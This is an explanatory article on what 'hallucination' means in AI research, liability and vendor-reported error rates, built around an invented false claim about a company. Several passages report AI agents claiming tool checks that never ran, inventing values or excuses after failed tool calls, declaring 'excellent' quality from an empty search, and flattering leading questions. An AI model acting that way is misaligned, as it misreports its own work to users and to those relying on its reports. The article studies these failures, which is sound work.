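# The Word "Hallucination" in AI Regulation, Liability and Product Claims

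## Which errors the word "hallucination" covers

In artificial intelligence, "hallucination" is the common name for false or unsupported output that a system presents as true. The word comes from psychiatry, where it means a vivid perception with no outside stimulus, according to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026). Computer scientists have borrowed it several times since the 1980s, with somewhat different meanings. People now use it for an invented court case, a misread document, an out-of-date fact, an arithmetic error and a claimed database search that never took place.

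These errors have different causes, and different people are in a position to prevent them. For example, a chatbot might write "The regulator fined Brackwell Foods for fraud in 2023" when no regulator has ever fined Brackwell Foods, a company invented for this example. The error may come from the provider, the company that develops an AI system and offers it to others, or from the deployer, the business or professional that uses the system at work or makes it available to customers. It may also come from a newspaper or the person who typed the question, and the sentence on the screen would look the same in every case.

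### How a language model produces text

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model calculates a probability for every token that could come next, given the text so far. The software picks one, usually one of the most probable, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. These steps do not include looking up facts. Once the reply contains "The regulator fined Brackwell Foods for", the word "fraud" is a likely continuation whether or not the regulator fined the company for fraud.

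The probabilities come from training, which *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) divides into three stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, and picks up grammar and many facts. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on pairs of instructions and good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank alternative responses, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and developers train the first model to produce responses that the second scores highly.

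Many products add a search step, which engineers call retrieval. Software turns the user's question into a query, fetches passages from the web or a company's own files, and puts them in the model's input with the question. The model then writes its answer token by token as before, but the passages influence the probabilities. Some systems can also send a request to another program, such as an official company register, and receive the result. Engineers call this a tool call, and they use the word "agent" for a system that makes a series of these calls to finish a task.

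Retrieval can lower error rates considerably. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that gpt-5-thinking's hallucination rate on a test called FActScore was 3.7% without web browsing and 1.0% with it. But retrieval can also cause new errors, since the system may fetch a page about another firm, a page that is false, or no page at all. It also adds a second standard of correctness, because an answer can match the page and still be false, or contradict the page and be true. Much of the disagreement over what counts as a hallucination arises because researchers have different standards in mind.

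### How the meaning widened

*Why "Hallucination"?* (Pearson, 2024) describes a use of the term in text processing that predates its use in computer vision, where accounts of the term often begin. In a 1982 report on automatic summarising, John Tait discussed a program called FRUMP, which tended to find in a text the story it was built to expect, whatever the text contained. Tait called this problem "the hallucination of matches". Tait objected partly because the program gave no sign of trouble, and thought it would probably be better for it to produce no analysis and indicate that it could not process the text.

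Image researchers first used "hallucination" for something a program was meant to do. Eric Mjolsness used it in 1985 for the first stage of a method for cleaning up fingerprint images, in which a network generated clean fingerprint-like patterns from random input. Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade's "Hallucinating Faces", from around 2000, described an algorithm that enlarged low-resolution pictures of faces by filling in plausible pixels. Vision researchers only later began to use the word for a mistake, such as a caption that mentions an object missing from the picture (Ji, Lee and colleagues, *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, 2022).

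Machine translation made the negative sense familiar in language research. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) applied the word to translations "completely untethered from the source material", which excluded ordinary mistranslations. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) still placed hallucinations at the extreme end of translation failures.

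Research on summarisation set a lower threshold. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), a summary was hallucinated if even a few words of it lacked support in the article, whether or not they were true. One system, for example, added the year 2016 to a summary of a story about the London mayoral election. The year was right, but it counted as a hallucination because the article did not give it. Trained annotators checked summaries of 500 BBC articles and found hallucinations in more than 70% of the one-sentence summaries. Over 90% of the material from outside the article was wrong. In that setting, "unsupported" was therefore a fairly good stand-in for "false", although Maynez and colleagues thought true additions were acceptable if they improved the summary.

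Two years later, Ji and colleagues defined hallucination as output that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", which became the standard definition. They applied it strictly, counting even a person's real email address reproduced from the training data as a hallucination, because the address was not in the input.

When a chatbot answers a question without any documents, there is no source text for the answer to be unfaithful to, so the definition widened to include false claims about the world. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) distinguished closed-domain hallucination, which concerns material supplied to the model, from open-domain hallucination, which is confident false information about the world without reference to any particular input. It also acknowledged that the word may make the model sound human. Huang and colleagues, also in 2023, treated factual error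 as the main form of hallucination in chatbots.

In 2018 "hallucination" meant a translation with no connection to its original, but the word has since been extended to the actions of AI agents. *StateMirror* (2026) reports hallucinated tool calls, which are requests based on wrong assumptions about the files and programs around the agent, in 1,931 of 4,398 recorded runs of coding agents (43.9%). Nearly a third of the runs that solved their task contained at least one. In legal scholarship, *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) uses the word even more broadly, to include excessive flattery, oversimplification, a false impression of consensus, and worse answers to badly spelled questions.

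### The two main divisions

Researchers divide hallucinations into types, and two divisions are common. The older one separates intrinsic from extrinsic hallucinations. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. Ji and colleagues give the example of a summary that says the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2021, when the source article says 2019. An extrinsic hallucination is a statement that the source neither supports nor contradicts, and it may be true. Suppose a chatbot retrieves a page about Brackwell Foods. If the page reports that the regulator closed its inquiry without a penalty, the false sentence about the fine is intrinsic. If the page only lists the firm's products, the same sentence is extrinsic.

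The newer division, from Huang and colleagues, separates factuality from faithfulness. A factuality hallucination conflicts with verifiable facts or is an invention that nobody can verify, such as a "Parisian tiger" driven to extinction by the building of the Eiffel Tower. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instruction, the supplied documents or the model's own earlier reasoning. If a user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and the model replies that the capital of France is Paris, the reply is a faithfulness hallucination even though it is true. It is also a faithfulness hallucination when a model correctly reduces an equation to 2x = 8 and then concludes that x = 3.

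*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) keeps the older term "intrinsic" for conflict with the input, but redefines "extrinsic" as conflict with the model's training data and removes factual accuracy from the definition. In the paper's example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. By late 2024 that answer is false, but it agrees with the training data, so the model has not hallucinated. Conversely, if a user supplies a document placing the 2024 Games on Mars and asks what location the document gives, a model that answers "Paris" has hallucinated because its answer conflicts with the document, even though the Games were held in Paris.

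Their reason is practical. Abstention, where a model declines to answer when it lacks the information, stops the model inventing things but leaves it no better informed, while retrieval adds the missing facts. The drawback is that outsiders can seldom inspect a model's training data. Bang and colleagues get round this by testing on Wikipedia, which they assume most advanced models have seen, and on things that do not exist. A customer or a judge with one disputed sentence cannot do this. The field has not settled on their scheme either. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts it, while *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still ties hallucination to a mismatch with observable facts.

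### Six causes of one false sentence

Sorting the errors by what went wrong in producing the sentence about Brackwell Foods helps identify who could have prevented them, which none of the divisions above was meant to do.

| What went wrong | How it produces the false fine | Who could have prevented it | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The training data holds almost nothing on the firm, and the model completes a familiar pattern | Provider | Abstention, or retrieval of the regulator's records |
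| Misapplied knowledge | The model answers one wording of the question correctly and another falsely | Provider | Changes to the instructions or sampling settings; comparing answers across wordings |
| Page about another firm | The search fetches a report on Brackwell Farms, which did pay a fine | Whoever runs the search, provider or deployer | Matching firms by registration number; showing the source beside the claim |
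| False or outdated page | The search fetches an old copy of a news story that the newspaper has since corrected | The publisher, and whoever maintains the document collection | Correcting the story, refreshing the collection, showing the date |
| Leading question | The user asks why the regulator fined the firm, and the model supplies a reason | Provider; to some extent the user | Training that rewards correcting a false premise; a neutral question |
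| False report of a check | The chatbot reports a search of the register that never ran or that returned nothing usable | Whoever built the software around the model, and the provider | Clear error signals; comparing the report with the log of tool calls |

Missing knowledge has the best-developed theory. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, start from the idea that writing only true sentences is at least as hard as telling true sentences from false ones. Imagine a test set that is half true sentences and half plausible false ones. Count the model as accepting a sentence whenever it assigns that sentence more than a set probability. The share of sentences it sorts wrongly then puts a floor under its rate of false output:

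error rate ≥ 2 × (share sorted wrongly) − (number of valid sentences ÷ number of false ones) − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is roughly how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in the training text. It is normally small after pre-training. The middle term is also small when there are many possible wrong answers. A birthday has 364 wrong answers and follows no pattern a model could learn, so the floor on the error rate is high. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a freshly pre-trained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The legal history of an obscure company is much like a birthday in this respect.

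Li and colleagues attribute hallucination to predicting probable next words. Kalai and colleagues disagree, arguing that the errors come from fitting a model to the distribution of language, whatever order the model writes in. They also point out that a model that always answered "I don't know" would make no such errors. They argue that models rarely abstain because most tests award a point for a correct answer and nothing for a blank, so models score better by guessing.

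In the second row of the table, the model has the information but still gives a wrong answer under some wordings of the question. It correctly says that the regulator imposed no penalty when asked how the case against Brackwell Foods ended, but wrongly reports a fine when asked what the outcome of the case was. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, call this a semantic illusion and use "confabulation" only for a confident error that persists through every rewording they try. (The US standards body NIST uses "confabulation" for the whole class of errors, so the word needs defining wherever it appears.) They take the name "semantic illusion" from a puzzle in which people readily answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, though they know that it was Noah.

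The Moses question and leading questions both rest on a false premise, so the second and fifth rows overlap. Li and colleagues class the leading-question case as sycophancy and connect it with human feedback, because if raters prefer replies that agree with them, training rewards agreement. The user has only a small part in this error, since people ask chatbots about rumours because they do not know whether the rumours are true.

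In the third and fourth rows, the search step returns a page but the answer is still false, and the two errors need very different remedies. When the page is about Brackwell Farms, the answer misreports it, and a user who opened the link would see the mistake. This is a source error, an output that misreports, mixes up or goes beyond the documents it draws on. When the page is an uncorrected news story, the answer reports it accurately, so a user who checked would find the same false claim there. Improving how the model reads its sources would not fix this error.

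The sixth row can contain two falsehoods, one about the fine and one about the check. A chatbot that claimed to have consulted the register without doing so would have misled its user even if a regulator had fined the company. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, found that in 0 to 42.5% of recorded runs, depending on the model, agents reported tool results without having run any tool. The main reason was the surrounding software, which let a model write a request and a final answer in one response and then ended the run before carrying out the request.

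A related failure occurs when the tool runs but returns nothing usable. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, forced a model to query fictional company systems and fed it broken results. In 14.1% of its replies, the model either gave a value that the result could not support or declined with a made-up excuse. It never did this when the tool returned an explicit error, but it did so 45.3% of the time when the tool reported success with the value blacked out. Adding one sentence that required the model to state whether the retrieval had worked before it answered cut the overall rate to 0.87%. The main results come from a single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they suggest that the people who write the tools and the instructions could prevent much of this error.

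The same kind of failure can also produce a false all-clear. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a case from the development of a manufacturing analytics platform. An agent was asked for defect trends at one workstation and searched with an identifier it had invented. The search found no rows, and the agent reported that quality was excellent. Similarly, if Brackwell Foods had really paid a fine, an agent that searched under an invented company number could have reported that there was none.

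### What some definitions leave out

Several definitions would exclude some of the errors in this table. The clearest case is the false news story, which does Brackwell Foods the same damage whatever the error is called. If hallucination means unfaithfulness to the source, an accurate report of a false page is not a hallucination. Bang and colleagues would go further. Under their definition, if the uncorrected story was in the training data, the model could repeat it without being given the page and still not hallucinate.

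Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, try to accommodate the different uses of the word by making the standard explicit. Whoever applies the word must first name a reference world (what counts as true), what the model could see of it, and which source takes precedence in a conflict. Each claim in the output is then true, false or unknown by that standard, and the output is a hallucination if at least one claim is false. The sentence about Brackwell Foods is not a hallucination if the reference is the retrieved news story, but it is one if the reference is the regulator's records. The definition makes these conflicting verdicts comparable, though it does not specify which reference to choose.

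Liu and colleagues also exclude bad planning from correct beliefs and what they call incentive errors, in which a model may register its own uncertainty but training or instructions push it towards a confident answer. Read literally, the second exclusion would remove many leading-question cases and a good share of the guesses that Kalai and colleagues describe. Yet the formal test considers only the claims in the output, so it would count the false fine as a hallucination whatever had caused it. Whether an error is excluded depends on what happened inside the model, which a reader can't determine from the sentence alone.

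Kim and colleagues use confidence to decide which errors count as hallucinations. Their definition excludes a reply that begins "I am not sure, but I think the regulator fined Brackwell Foods", because it expresses uncertainty. That is sensible for the reader, who has been warned, but the company may well feel that the warning makes little difference. Theirs is also a minority usage so far, since only 35% of the research papers they audited define hallucination as a confident or plausible error.

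At the other extreme, some theorists count every mistake. Cossio's *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) sets out a proof that hallucination is inevitable in any computable language model. The proof defines hallucination as any mismatch between the model's output and the single correct answer, so on a literal reading "I don't know" is a hallucination too. The theorem is therefore consistent with Kalai and colleagues' observation that a model which always abstained would avoid these errors. Because the proof's definition is so broad, it excuses a confident false statement about a named company much less than theKEY phrase "hallucinations are inevitable" suggests.

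### Fault, strict liability and remedies

Lawyers analyze the same sentence by starting with a harmed party and a possible defendant. Fault-based liability requires proof that the defendant failed to take due care or acted with a culpable state of mind, such as knowing that a statement was false. The cause of the error therefore matters a great deal. Brackwell Foods might show that a deployer's search tool matched firms by the first word of their names, which looks careless. If the error was a guess by a model that its provider had tested thoroughly, it would be harder to prove that anyone was at fault.

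Strict liability does not depend on fault. In the standard example, a person injured by a defective product need not show that the manufacturer was careless. The claimant must still prove the other elements of the claim, usually a defect, a legally recognised harm and a causal link between the two, and the defendant may still have defences. The cause of the error still matters because it helps to establish whose product or publication did the harm. Which rule applies depends on the country and the type of claim.

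The conditions for a claim can also depend on what the claimant asks for. Damages are money, normally to make up for harm that has already happened, such as a contract that Brackwell Foods lost because a customer read the false sentence. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and a defendant who disobeys risks a further penalty. In German law, for instance, a claimant can generally demand an end to an unlawful statement without proving fault, while a claim for damages usually requires intent or negligence.

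An injunction also raises the question of whether the defendant can comply. If the false statement about the fine comes from one outdated page, the operator can remove that page from its collection. If the statement comes from a guess, there is no page to remove, and a differently worded question may bring it back. The provider may then have to filter what the system produces about Brackwell Foods, or stop it from answering questions about the company.

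## What is lost when different errors share one score

A hallucination rate is the share of checked outputs that count as hallucinations under a stated definition, task and judge. Suppose two chatbots each get 10 of 100 questions wrong. The first lacks the facts for all ten. The second has the facts and answers correctly when the user words the questions differently. Both have a rate of 10%, but the first needs new information, while the second may need only a change to its instructions. Critics argue that the single score leads developers to the wrong remedy. Kim and colleagues, who divide confident errors into confabulations and semantic illusions, tested that claim.

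### How researchers count errors

They began by collecting all 91 text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and recording how each defined the word. Of these papers, 35% counted only confident or plausible errors, 40% counted any factual error, however tentatively the model expressed it, 21% counted departures from a source, and 4% counted contradictions within a single response. Comparing hallucination rates across these groups therefore tells us little.

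The audit also looked at whether researchers had diagnosed the errors before choosing a remedy. Only 31 of the papers both defined hallucination as factual error and took some account of uncertainty. A subset of these, amounting to 15% of the full sample, concluded that at least some errors required external knowledge or retraining. Most of that subset (11% of the full sample) had never checked whether the errors went away under a different wording, instruction or setting. These papers may have been right about the remedy, but they had not ruled out a simpler one.

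Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers, who answered before seeing the team's hypotheses. Of these, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. Asked which distinctions mattered most for sorting hallucinations, 19 chose the one between a model lacking the relevant knowledge and misapplying it. The sample is small, but it suggests that researchers use a single score more out of habit than because they believe in it.

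### The re-elicitation test

Kim and colleagues separate missing knowledge from misapplied knowledge by asking the same question in many ways. They start with a trivia question that has a short, known answer. If the model answers it correctly, there is no error to classify. If the model gets it wrong, they ask again in up to 30 paraphrases that add no hints. They combine each paraphrase with several instructions, such as "Return a concise answer only", and with five sampling settings, which control how much chance enters into the choice of each token. The question then receives one of three labels:

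- Semantic illusion: at least one combination produces the correct answer.
- Expressed uncertainty: no combination produces the correct answer, but in at least one the model hedges or declines to answer.
- Confabulation: every combination produces a confident wrong answer.

One correct answer is enough for the label "semantic illusion," even if the model replies "I don't know" every other time. Trying more paraphrases can therefore turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion, but never the reverse, so the confabulation share is an upper limit on the knowledge that rewording cannot bring out. In practice, about ten paraphrases are enough, because the resulting labels agree closely with those from the full set of 30 (a kappa of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

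The test is generous about what counts as knowledge, since a model needs only one correct answer in 450 attempts (30 paraphrases, each tried with three instructions and five settings). For the typical semantic illusion, the two models answered only 13% and 17% of the variants correctly. The team confirmed that the paraphrases did not make the right answer more probable on average, which rules out accidental hints, but a model could still pass through a lucky guess on a question with only a few plausible answers.

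### What the correction methods achieved

The team then ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on two fairly small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. (8B and 12B are their sizes in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.) Some methods compare several answers to the same question, some use the model's internal activity, and some supply outside information. The team gave the methods only the original questions, not the paraphrases or the labels.

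The researchers labelled the questions twice, first with every instruction demanding an answer, then with an added instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. The last four rows of the table are averages for seven methods that rely on estimates of the model's uncertainty.

| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wrongly answered questions, answer demanded | 36% | 62% | 2% |
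| Share of wrongly answered questions, "I don't know" invited | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Errors missed, answer demanded | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Errors missed, "I don't know" invited | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |
| Detected errors corrected, answer demanded | 3.9% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| Detected errors corrected, "I don't know" invited | 2.2% | 30.4% | 0.4% |

The correction rates are the strongest evidence against a single score. Suppose a developer tries one of these methods on 100 detected errors. At rates of 30% for semantic illusions and 4% for confabulations, the developer could expect about 27 corrections if 90 of the errors were semantic illusions and ten were confabulations, but about seven if the proportions were reversed. If the developer published only the total, it would reflect the mix of errors in the test as much as the quality of the method.

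The detection results are less clear. When the instructions demanded an answer, the methods missed confabulations and semantic illusions about equally often. When the instructions invited the model to say "I don't know", the methods missed half of the few confabulations that remained. But the individual methods varied so much, with a standard deviation of more than 20 points in every column, that the averages are a poor guide to any one of them. Kim and colleagues also found that these methods gave their highest hallucination scores to questions in the expressed-uncertainty group, and they conclude that a detector can look good just by finding doubt the model has already expressed. That conclusion needs some care because the label applies to the question as a whole, and the model may have hedged on a paraphrase after answering the original confidently.

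The same feature of the labels affects the most striking figure in the table, the fall in confabulations from 36% to 4%. A single hedge in any combination removes the label, even though someone who typed the original question could still have received a confident falsehood. The fall therefore doesn't show that nearly nine in ten confabulations would disappear if developers gave models permission to admit ignorance. The share of semantic illusions could not have fallen, because a correct answer outranks "I don't know", so the table doesn't show how often the models would have abstained on those questions.

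The study is also limited to two models well below the frontier and to short trivia questions without documents, so it includes no source errors. Its labels depend on which paraphrases the researchers happened to try.

### One statistical explanation

Kalai and colleagues, by contrast, use one argument to cover many kinds of error. They give a lower bound on how often a model produces false output, based on how badly it distinguishes true sentences from false ones. The bound holds whatever makes the model bad at this, so they can draw on causes already identified in decades of research on classification errors.

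The causes Kalai and colleagues list include facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, and models that are badly suited to the task. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", the model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. It receives the word in chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K) rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that works through problems step by step before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Kalai and colleagues also list falsehoods in the training data, questions unlike anything in that data, and problems that no computer could solve in a reasonable time, such as breaking a strong cipher. Their single explanation therefore covers a range of causes, several of which call for different repairs.

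The argument also relies on pre-training to keep miscalibration small. Pre-training penalises a model for giving low probability to the text it sees. If the model systematically gave too much or too little probability to the sentences it ranked as likely, rescaling those probabilities would reduce the penalty, so training tends to remove the mismatch. Later training can bring it back. GPT-4's probabilities closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards.

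Later training could teach a model to abstain, but tests that reward guessing discourage this. On such a test, a guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*, while "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing is the better choice however small *p* is. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

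They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions for each question and charging *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer still earns one point and an abstention still earns zero. The expected score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A wrong answer costs one point at a threshold of 0.5, three points at 0.75 and nine points at 0.9. (The preprint gives the middle penalty as 2, but the formula gives 3.)

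The effect on rankings can be large. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. The first abstains on the remaining 40, while the second guesses whatever the threshold and gets eight right and 32 wrong.

| Scoring rule | Cost of a wrong answer | Model that abstains | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 0 | 60 | 68 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 36 |
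| Threshold 0.75 | 3 | 60 | −28 |
| Threshold 0.9 | 9 | 60 | −220 |

Kalai and colleagues want this rule in the main benchmarks because they think a few specialist hallucination tests would have little influence beside dozens of tests that reward guessing. They moved the complaint about scoring into the title of the version that *Nature* published in May, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

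*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), a study of which names language models recognise, found that some models often answered "unknown" when asked about obscure people, while others always produced a confident biography. A score based on how often a model gave a biography would have favoured the second group, so the study gave no credit for a fluent biography of the wrong person.

### Whether the two accounts conflict

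The two accounts mostly answer different questions. Kalai and colleagues explain why models produce falsehoods and why they guess when they could abstain. Kim and colleagues ask which interventions correct a particular wrong answer. Errors can share a statistical origin and still need different repairs. Both teams also distinguish "I don't know" from hallucination. Confabulations fell sharply after the invitation to abstain, roughly as Kalai and colleagues would predict if many were guesses.

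The penalty for wrong answers treats all confident errors alike, and a model can avoid it most quickly by abstaining. When the model has no access to the fact, abstaining is the best it can do without outside help. With a semantic illusion, abstaining also prevents the falsehood, but it withholds an answer that the model could have given. Better recall would earn more points under the same rule, but a developer could not tell from the total whether to improve recall or abstention first. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme ignores differences in the seriousness of errors, so a wrong birthday loses as many points as a made-up accusation of fraud.

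The penalty also works only if the model can usefully estimate its own chance of being right. A model that is wrongly 95% confident in an answer will still give it when the threshold is 90%. Interpretability research, which studies the calculations inside a model, can investigate whether models have such an estimate and for which errors.

### What models register before they answer

In 2025, Ferrando and colleagues found that patterns of activity in Google's Gemma 2 associated with known people and things suppress refusals, as Kazei (2026) recounts in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*. Lindsey and colleagues confirmed the effect in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 the same year. This suggests that an answer can go wrong when a company's name is common in the training data but its legal history is not. The familiar name may suppress a refusal even though the model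 has no information about a fine.

Kazei's experiments suggest that whether a model declines to answer does not always depend on whether it knows the answer. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, declined 147 of 784 questions, and all 147 were about events after its training data ended. Nearly all the questions about such events named a year. On obscure facts from before the cutoff, the model was wrong about two-thirds of the time and never declined, so its refusals seem to have followed the dates in the questions more than gaps in its knowledge.

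Kazei then altered the model's internal state just before it produced its first token. Shifting the state in one direction made wrong answers open like refusals, though only about a third became actual refusals. Shifting it in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers but left correct answers intact. Kazei concludes that this direction controls how the reply opens, not the knowledge behind it. A developer could therefore lower a model's hallucination rate by making it decline more readily, without making it better informed.

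Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked at questions that have no available answer, using ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before each reply began, they calculated a margin:

margin = score of the likeliest token that opens an answer − score of the likeliest token that opens an abstention

A positive margin predicts that the model will answer, and this matched its actual behaviour in 97.6% of cases. The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models' internal calculations carried information about whether an answer was available. But it was still positive for an average of 27% of unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% to 41% across models. The parts of the network that favoured answering tended to act early, while those that favoured abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the result.

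Strengthening the parts that favoured abstaining cut answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised needless abstentions on answerable ones from 32.0% to 41.5%. A small separate program that read the signals from both groups of parts made the right choice between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own margins did, and reduced needless abstentions to 12.7%. These results support the hope behind the scoring proposal, since the models contained information that their answers did not use well. They do not cover wrong answers to answerable questions.

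### Refusal training and false associations

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) show that a remedy suited to one kind of error can largely fail on another. They gave two open models more than 12,000 sentences to complete, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". A model that answers "Chicago" is wrong but draws on a real association, since Obama's name often appears with that city. A model that places an obscure woman called Brenda Johnston in Portland may have no such association to draw on.

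To separate the two cases, the team blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the end of the sentence and measured how far the model's probabilities moved. A large shift meant the wrong answer depended on something the model had learned about the person, and the team called it an associated hallucination. They called errors with a small shift unassociated. They then trained a model to refuse one type of error while keeping its correct answers. It learned to refuse 82% of the unassociated errors. When they trained it on the associated errors instead, it refused only 33%, because inside the model these errors look much like correct recall.

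Automatic detectors had the same difficulty. On the Llama model, methods that read internal signals scored between 0.86 and 0.93 on unassociated errors but between 0.48 and 0.69 on associated errors, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. These detectors appear to register whether the model is drawing on something it has learned, not whether its answer is true.

The choice of test questions can hide this weakness. For the least popular subjects, 94% of the Llama model's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. For the most popular, the figures were 34% and 14%, so associated errors made up nearly three in ten mistakes. A developer who tested refusal training on obscure names would get an excellent result and could be surprised by how many errors about famous people remained.

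Consistency checks, which put the same question to a model several times and flag answers that vary, have a similar weakness. Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, distinguish transient errors, which change from one attempt to the next, from stubborn errors, which stay the same. A stubborn error passes a consistency check as easily as a fact does. Liew et al. instead add small random changes to the model's numerical representation of the question and measure how sharply its internal gradients react, on the theory that a memorised error has less support than a fact and so produces a stronger reaction. The method needs access to the model's parameters, which a business that rents a model from a provider normally does not have.

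Kim and colleagues' test for confabulation requires only that the model is never right and never expresses doubt, so both transient and stubborn errors could meet it. Replacing one score with three would therefore still group together some errors that have different remedies.

### Stored facts that a model fails to recall

The evidence so far comes mostly from small models, and the mix of errors may differ in large ones. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the missing name or date, then either let it continue or asked for the missing item. They counted the fact as stored if most of the model's gradable answers to either task were correct. They counted it as known only if the model also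 passed four ordinary questions without the passage. Two of these reversed the fact, for example by asking which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club instead of where Oasis played theirs.

The leading models had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them directly. Letting the models reason before answering recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, compared with at most about 20% of the facts they had not stored. In Google's Gemma 3 family, going from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters cut the share of unstored facts from 85% to 23%, while failures of recall became more common. A developer who treated every wrong answer as a gap in the training data would be working on a problem that the best models have mostly overcome, at least for facts in Wikipedia, though the regulatory history of a small company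 may well be missing altogether.

Calderon and colleagues found that changing the wording of the questions had no significant effect on performance across 104 statistical comparisons, which appears to contradict the idea of a semantic illusion. Both results can hold, because Calderon and colleagues compared overall performance on two wordings, while Kim and colleagues looked for a single success among hundreds of attempts. A new wording can correct some answers and make others wrong without changing the average. Still, the comparison suggests that no one style of question is likely to fix semantic illusions in general, and that a developer would need to compare several answers or let the model reason for longer.

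### What retrieval fixes and what it adds

Of the approaches that Kim and colleagues tested, only those that supplied external knowledge corrected a meaningful share of confabulations, where the model lacks a fact, and even they corrected only about 20%. They corrected a larger share of semantic illusions, where the model already had access to the answer. They also flagged all three kinds of response at similar rates, so they brought in outside material whether or not the model lacked anything. Kim and colleagues think the result depends on whether the retrieved material contains the missing fact.

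Kalai and colleagues also doubt that search is a complete solution. If the search finds nothing useful, a test that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards a guess. Search also does not help a model count the letters in a word.

Retrieval can also create conditions that a model handles badly. Two of the three tests that Nguyen and colleagues used supplied a text that looked relevant but lacked the answer, or left out a document needed to work it out. They ran no live search, but a search engine that returns a nearly relevant page creates the same conditions. The models' internal signals separated answerable from unanswerable questions least well in one of these two tests, where Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.64 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

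The chatbot described earlier reports a false fine against Brackwell Foods under one wording of the question but not another. Its developer sees only a high hallucination rate, assumes that the model lacks the facts, and gives it a search tool. The search sometimes returns a report about Brackwell Farms, a different company that did pay a fine, and the chatbot now gives a false answer to some users whose wording used to get a true one. If the tool corrects as many answers as it spoils, the hallucination rate will not change.

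## How vendors build and advertise hallucination rates

To publish a hallucination rate, a vendor must decide what counts as an error, which tasks to sample, who judges the outputs, whether to include abstentions, and how to grade severity. Each decision can change the figure severalfold without anyone falsifying a result, and buyers often see only the figure.

### Several rates from one set of outputs

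Suppose a vendor tests a chatbot that answers questions about companies and links each answer to a document. Reviewers check 1,000 replies. They find 700 true answers that the linked document supports, 60 true answers that it does not support, 100 false answers and 140 abstentions. The chatbot hedged 30 of the false answers and stated the other 70 confidently. Ten of the false answers were severe, such as one saying that a regulator had fined Brackwell Foods for fraud. The reviewers also split the 860 answers into 8,600 separate claims and find that 129 are false.

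| What the vendor counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Severe false answers, among all replies | 10 ÷ 1,000 | 1% |
| False claims, among all claims | 129 ÷ 8,600 | 1.5% |
| Confident false answers, among all replies | 70 ÷ 1,000 | 7% |
| False answers, among all replies | 100 ÷ 1,000 | 10% |
| False answers, among questions the chatbot answered | 100 ÷ 860 | 11.6% |
| False or unsupported answers, among all replies | 160 ÷ 1,000 | 16% |
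| False answers, among replies that were not true answers | 100 ÷ 240 | 41.7% |

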